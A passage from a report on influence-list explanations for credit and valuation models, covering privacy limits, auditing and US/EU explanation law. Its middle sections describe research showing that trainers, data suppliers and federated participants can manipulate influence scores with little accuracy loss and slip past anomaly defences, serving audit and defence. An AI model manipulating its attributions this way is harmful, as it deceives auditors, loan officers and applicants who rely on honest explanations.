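A smaller ε gives stronger protection. One record can multiply the chance of a result by about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and by about 55 at ε = 4. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions.

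A list of real records can't usefully meet this standard. Suppose one past applicant's combination of facts is unique. If that applicant were not in the data, the screen could never show the record. Under the formula, the probability of showing it when the applicant is in the data can then be at most δ. Developers choose a tiny δ, so the record would almost never appear, however influential it was.

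A bank could add noise to the influence scores and release them without the records, but this also has problems. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, calculated the influence of 100 training images on one prediction by a small digit classifier. Most scores were close to zero, and a few were very large. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that any one record could cause. Capping the scores at a low level reduces the noise needed but makes the most influential cases look like many others, while a cap high enough to keep them distinct requires noise that hides the other scores. Even with tight caps, the noise needed was at least as large as the average score. Each new list of scores also uses up more of the privacy allowance, which is a serious problem for a bank that makes thousands of decisions.

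Developers can also add the noise during training. Anything later calculated from the model alone then has the same protection. An influence list doesn't, because the software has to use the training records again to rank them. Fu and colleagues describe an exception for methods such as TracIn, which can give a person the score of their own record while protecting everyone else's. The exception doesn't cover giving an analyst the scores for the whole training set, so it doesn't cover showing a loan officer a ranking of other people's records either.

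Private training also changes which cases rank highest. Fu and colleagues trained a small network on photographs with and without the noise, then compared the 100 most influential images for a sample of predictions:

| Privacy setting | Overlap using TracIn | Overlap using a second method |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (ε = 68) | 52% | 39% |
| Medium (ε = 7) | 46% | 41% |
| Strong (ε = 4) | 47% | 41% |

The weak setting gives almost no formal privacy protection, yet about half the list changed. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between training runs, so the table probably overstates how much privacy protection alters the list. The new list may accurately show which cases influenced the new model, but a bank couldn't use it to explain the old model's decisions.

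Developers who use the scores to find mislabeled data lose less from private training. When Fu and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, the scores from privately trained models were only slightly worse at finding those images.

Fu and colleagues see more promise in methods that count only nearby training cases, which limit each record's effect by design. One such method guesses at random when a new case is too far from the training data. But counting only nearby cases moves towards explaining decisions by similar cases, and could leave out distant cases that did influence the model.

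### House sales and public records

Sale prices and addresses are public in many places, so a list of influential sales often reveals little that a neighbour couldn't look up. An appraisal firm still has to protect unpublished details, such as an owner's reason for selling or notes on the inside of a home, and a data vendor may object to revealing which sales it holds. But the firm rarely needs to replace the prices or add noise to them, so an appraiser can check the listed sales against the public record. When a bank hides its loan records to protect borrowers, a loan officer can't check the list as easily and has to place more trust in whoever produced it.

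### Different influence scores with nearly the same accuracy

Whoever trains a model can manipulate its influence scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, assumed that the training records were genuine and the software calculated influence correctly, so only the model differed from the one honest training would have produced.

One motive for falsifying influence scores is money. Some schemes pay data suppliers according to the influence of their records, so a supplier could collude with the person training the model. Another motive is to cause unfairness. Developers sometimes use influence scores to decide how much weight each training case should get in a second, fairer model, and false scores can undermine that correction.

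For the payment motive, they trained logistic regression models on features that a neural network had extracted from three collections of photographs. They picked training images at random and tried to move each one to first place in the influence ranking. This worked for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the collection, while accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. When they accepted accuracy losses of about four to six points, it worked for 85% to 94%.

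The tests of the fairness motive used three standard tables of personal data, including a German credit data set. Altering the first model without changing any of its yes-or-no decisions increased the gap between groups' rates of favourable outcomes in the second model by as much as 16%, with similar accuracy.

This happens because many models can make nearly the same predictions while depending on different training cases. But Yadav and colleagues prove that, for some data sets, no logistic regression model can put a particular case near the top of the influence ranking. Cases that already had strong positive or negative influence were the easiest to move.

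These tests don't show how easily a vendor could alter the list for one loan decision. The image tests ranked cases by their combined influence on a whole set of predictions, and neither test involved a loan officer. But a vendor could have reasons to try, such as hiding records it had no right to use. A bank that checks only the model's accuracy probably wouldn't notice.

### Tampering by data suppliers

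The people who supply training data can also affect the ranking, even if the developer is honest. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied suppliers who earn money whenever their data rank among the most influential. A supplier could raise its share of the payments to between 185% and 643% of the original level by making small changes to real images and text. One of the two methods worked because unusual cases tend to rank high, which is also how lists nobody has tampered with expose unusual people.

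Loan records may be harder to alter unnoticed than photographs, because a bank can check a stated income against a payslip. Tampering would still matter to a lender that bought records from brokers or other lenders and paid more for influential ones.

Several banks could train one model together while each keeps its customers' files on its own computers. This protects customers, but no one can then inspect all the records behind the attribution scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant in such an arrangement could greatly increase its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy. The shares of most honest participants fell, and defences that look for unusual updates to the model did not catch the manipulation.

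### Checking a vendor's list

A loan officer can't test a list of influential cases between applications, so the bank or an outside auditor must test it before the bank buys the software and again after each update. The most informative check is to retrain the model from the vendor's data and settings, then compare the lists. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients has a single best fit, so an honest vendor's model and list should closely match the auditor's. A neural network's list can change from one training run to the next even without tampering, so an auditor would have to train several networks and ask about any case that ranks high only in the vendor's list.

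Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is at a low point of its training loss, which takes less computation. Influence functions assume that it is, but a model altered to change the scores may not be. A failed check doesn't prove tampering, since honest developers often stop training early.

The auditor should also choose the test cases. When Yadav and colleagues recalculated the rankings on cases that the tampering had not targeted, the chosen images were less likely to stay at the very top. For logistic regression, the auditor can also detect some invented scores by submitting test cases, because real scores follow a known formula. This check requires the scores for all the training cases, so the bank would need a contract that gives the auditor more than the five rows on the officer's screen.

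The German credit result shows that accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is too weak a test. An auditor should also compare the predicted probabilities of default with how often borrowers defaulted. If only 40% of the applicants with a predicted 64% chance of default defaulted, the vendor should explain the gap, whether or not anyone tampered with the list.

Cryptographic proofs, which Yadav and colleagues also propose, could show, without revealing the borrowers' records, that a vendor followed the stated training procedure. They would suit a bank that can't share its files with an auditor. But they can't show that the records were true, so they wouldn't reveal whether a supplier had altered the data before training. To check for that, the bank has to trace a sample of the listed loans back to the original applications and payment histories, starting with the loans that appear on the most lists.

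## What lending, valuation and data-protection law requires

US and EU law entitle many declined applicants to an explanation based on their own data. A list of influential training cases consists of other people's data, so a bank can't use it as that explanation. The bank can still use the list internally to help a loan officer check the model's recommendation.

### Reasons for a declined loan in the United States

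The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and national origin. It also gives declined applicants a right to a statement of the specific reasons for the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. Citing internal standards or telling applicants that their credit score was too low is not enough.

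According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on these notices, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's own record.

A lender who tells an applicant "You resemble five people who defaulted" does not meet this standard. Other people's defaults are not in the applicant's record, and the statement doesn't identify which of the applicant's own facts counted against them. The applicant learns little more than that their score was too low. The statement may also be untrue, because influential training cases don't have to resemble the applicant.

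Adding the traits the five defaulters share with the applicant wouldn't fix the notice. All six may rent their homes, but if most approved applicants also rent, renting may not have lowered the applicant's score.

The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people who barely passed. The table applies this method to a simple points system with invented figures.

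| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 12 | 38 | 26 |
| Recent missed payments | 15 | 34 | 19 |
| Length of credit history | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| Income | 41 | 39 | None |

The bank would list debt and missed payments, and probably credit history. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The bank doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, but the notice must include every principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection to creditworthiness seems odd.

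An influence list could show which past loans led the model to treat high debt as risky, but Regulation B doesn't require the bank to explain how the model learned this. The bank needs a ranking of the applicant's own facts, which is closer to what feature attributions such as SHAP provide. Boosted trees have no points table, so a lender that uses them has to choose an attribution method and check that its results are accurate.

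JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a review of legal developments in 2025, reports that CFPB examiners found some car lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs. These lenders had not validated how they selected the reasons in their notices.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB once gave lenders more detailed guidance on complex models. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. Circular 2023-03 dealt with how specific those reasons had to be. In its example, a lender that reduced someone's credit because of their shopping would probably have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and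 Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), withdrew 67 documents in all. The bureau's new policy was to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The notice claims that many of the documents misread the law, but it doesn't identify either circular as one of them, and it describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

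Such guidance was never binding, so withdrawing it did not change the act or Regulation B. A lender with an opaque model must still give specific reasons, but it has less official advice on how detailed they should be. It probably also faces less federal enforcement, which the bureau said it was reducing.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that holds lenders to the same duty. This may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, since the number and content are so similar. A lender should find the newer circular itself before citing it.

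The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns denial notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. A bank can still use influence lists to check its records for bias, but it is now under less federal pressure to do so. Examiners continue to review risks from lenders' models, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*.

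### The US rule on home-valuation models

In 2024, the CFPB and five other federal agencies adopted a quality-control rule for automated valuation models (also covered in JD Supra's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight*). As issued, the rule took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to mortgage lenders and companies that turn mortgages into securities when they use a model to value a borrower's main home for certain decisions.

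These companies need policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulation of data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with anti-discrimination law. None of these five standards requires the companies to explain an individual estimate.

A lender could still use influence lists as part of its controls. If a random test finds an estimate $80,000 above the sale price, the list might help the tester find a mistyped price in the training data. But the list wouldn't show whether the model is accurate in general. To check that, the lender has to compare many estimates with sale prices.

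The rule doesn't cover a model that a licensed appraiser uses to prepare an appraisal. The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants copies of the appraisal reports they use. If the appraiser put an influence list in the report, the applicant would therefore receive it, though any sale prices it shows are often public already.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

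Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

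The main ruling on what this information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

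An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the woman who was scored should receive her own data, the formula, and the value assigned to each factor. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. Disclosing that list raises the same problem as disclosing a list of influential training cases, because both contain other people's data.

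The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about income in the paper by Wachter and colleagues.

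Even a perfectly faithful influence list would not meet this standard by itself, because it doesn't tell applicants how the bank used their own data. The words "actually applied" also create a risk for banks that use a method like TREX, which explains a simpler imitation of the model. If the imitation relies on different facts from the real model, the explanation describes a procedure the bank didn't use.

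### Other people's data in an explanation

The Court held that if a company believes the information it owes an applicant contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant can see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law cannot decide the outcome in advance for every case.

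This procedure applies only to information that the bank has to provide, so not every declined applicant has a right to have a judge inspect the influence list. If the bank can explain the decision through the applicant's own income and debts, it may never need to disclose past borrowers' records. The Court has also held that companies should, where possible, provide information in ways that don't infringe other people's rights.

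The GDPR applies even if the list of training cases never leaves the bank. Showing past borrowers' records to a loan officer is a use of personal data, so the bank needs a legal basis for it and should show no more than the task requires. Removing names may not exempt the records if borrowers are still recognisable.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it doesn't list home valuation as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, and overrule it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

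An influence list could help an officer interpret the output, but the act doesn't require any particular kind of explanation. A list could also make oversight worse if it raises trust without improving decisions, which the pipe experiment by Zhou and colleagues did not rule out. A bank that presents its lists as oversight should test whether they help officers catch more of the model's mistakes.

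These duties do not apply to credit models yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers both the developers of these systems and the organisations that use them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also discusses a grace period that may give some existing systems longer.

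Banks must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Training for loan officers who use influence lists could explain why a nearly identical past applicant may be missing from a list and why the same unusual default keeps appearing.

### Explanations of individual decisions under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people, such as loan applicants, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

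It is less clear when this right starts to apply to credit decisions. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the oversight duties, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. This suggests the right may already apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the main obligations for those systems don't begin until December 2027. A cautious bank would start preparing now to give these explanations.

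### One declined applicant under both sets of rules

Suppose a bank approves applicants whose predicted chance of default is below 50%, declines those above 70%, and sends the rest to a loan officer. The applicant from the start of this report has a predicted chance of 64%, so an officer reviews the case along with the influence list, which shows four past borrowers who defaulted and one who repaid.

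The officer opens the old files and finds that one of the four borrowers recorded as defaulters had repaid. Developers correct the record and retrain the model, which now gives the applicant a 62% chance of default. The officer also notices that two of the other defaulters had just changed jobs, and sees in the applicant's file that the applicant started a new job last month. After weighing this with the applicant's debts and missed payments, the officer declines the loan.

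In the United States, the bank has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Because the model left the case undecided and the officer then declined it, the reasons must come from both the model's factors and the officer's review. The notice could give debt relative to income, recent missed payments and length of employment. The officer noticed the new job because of the list of past borrowers, but the reason for declining is the applicant's own employment, so the notice should not mention the five borrowers. If the defaulters had instead shared the applicant's national origin, the officer could not lawfully have declined the application for that reason.

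In the EU, the bank might argue that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions don't apply because the officer made the choice. That argument is strongest if officers actually overrule the model. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An officer who glances at five past loans and then approves whatever the model recommends may therefore make little legal difference.

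This argument matters less for loans covered by the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Under national laws due to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person also took part.

The bank should therefore be ready to tell the applicant which personal data it used, what part the model played, and why the officer declined the loan. It could add that the model would have predicted a chance of default below 50% if the applicant's monthly debt payments had been a third lower. The applicant could then point out that one of those debts was already paid off. If the applicant instead disputed the past loans used to train the model, and the bank had to provide information about them, the authority or court would decide how much of the past borrowers' records the applicant could see.
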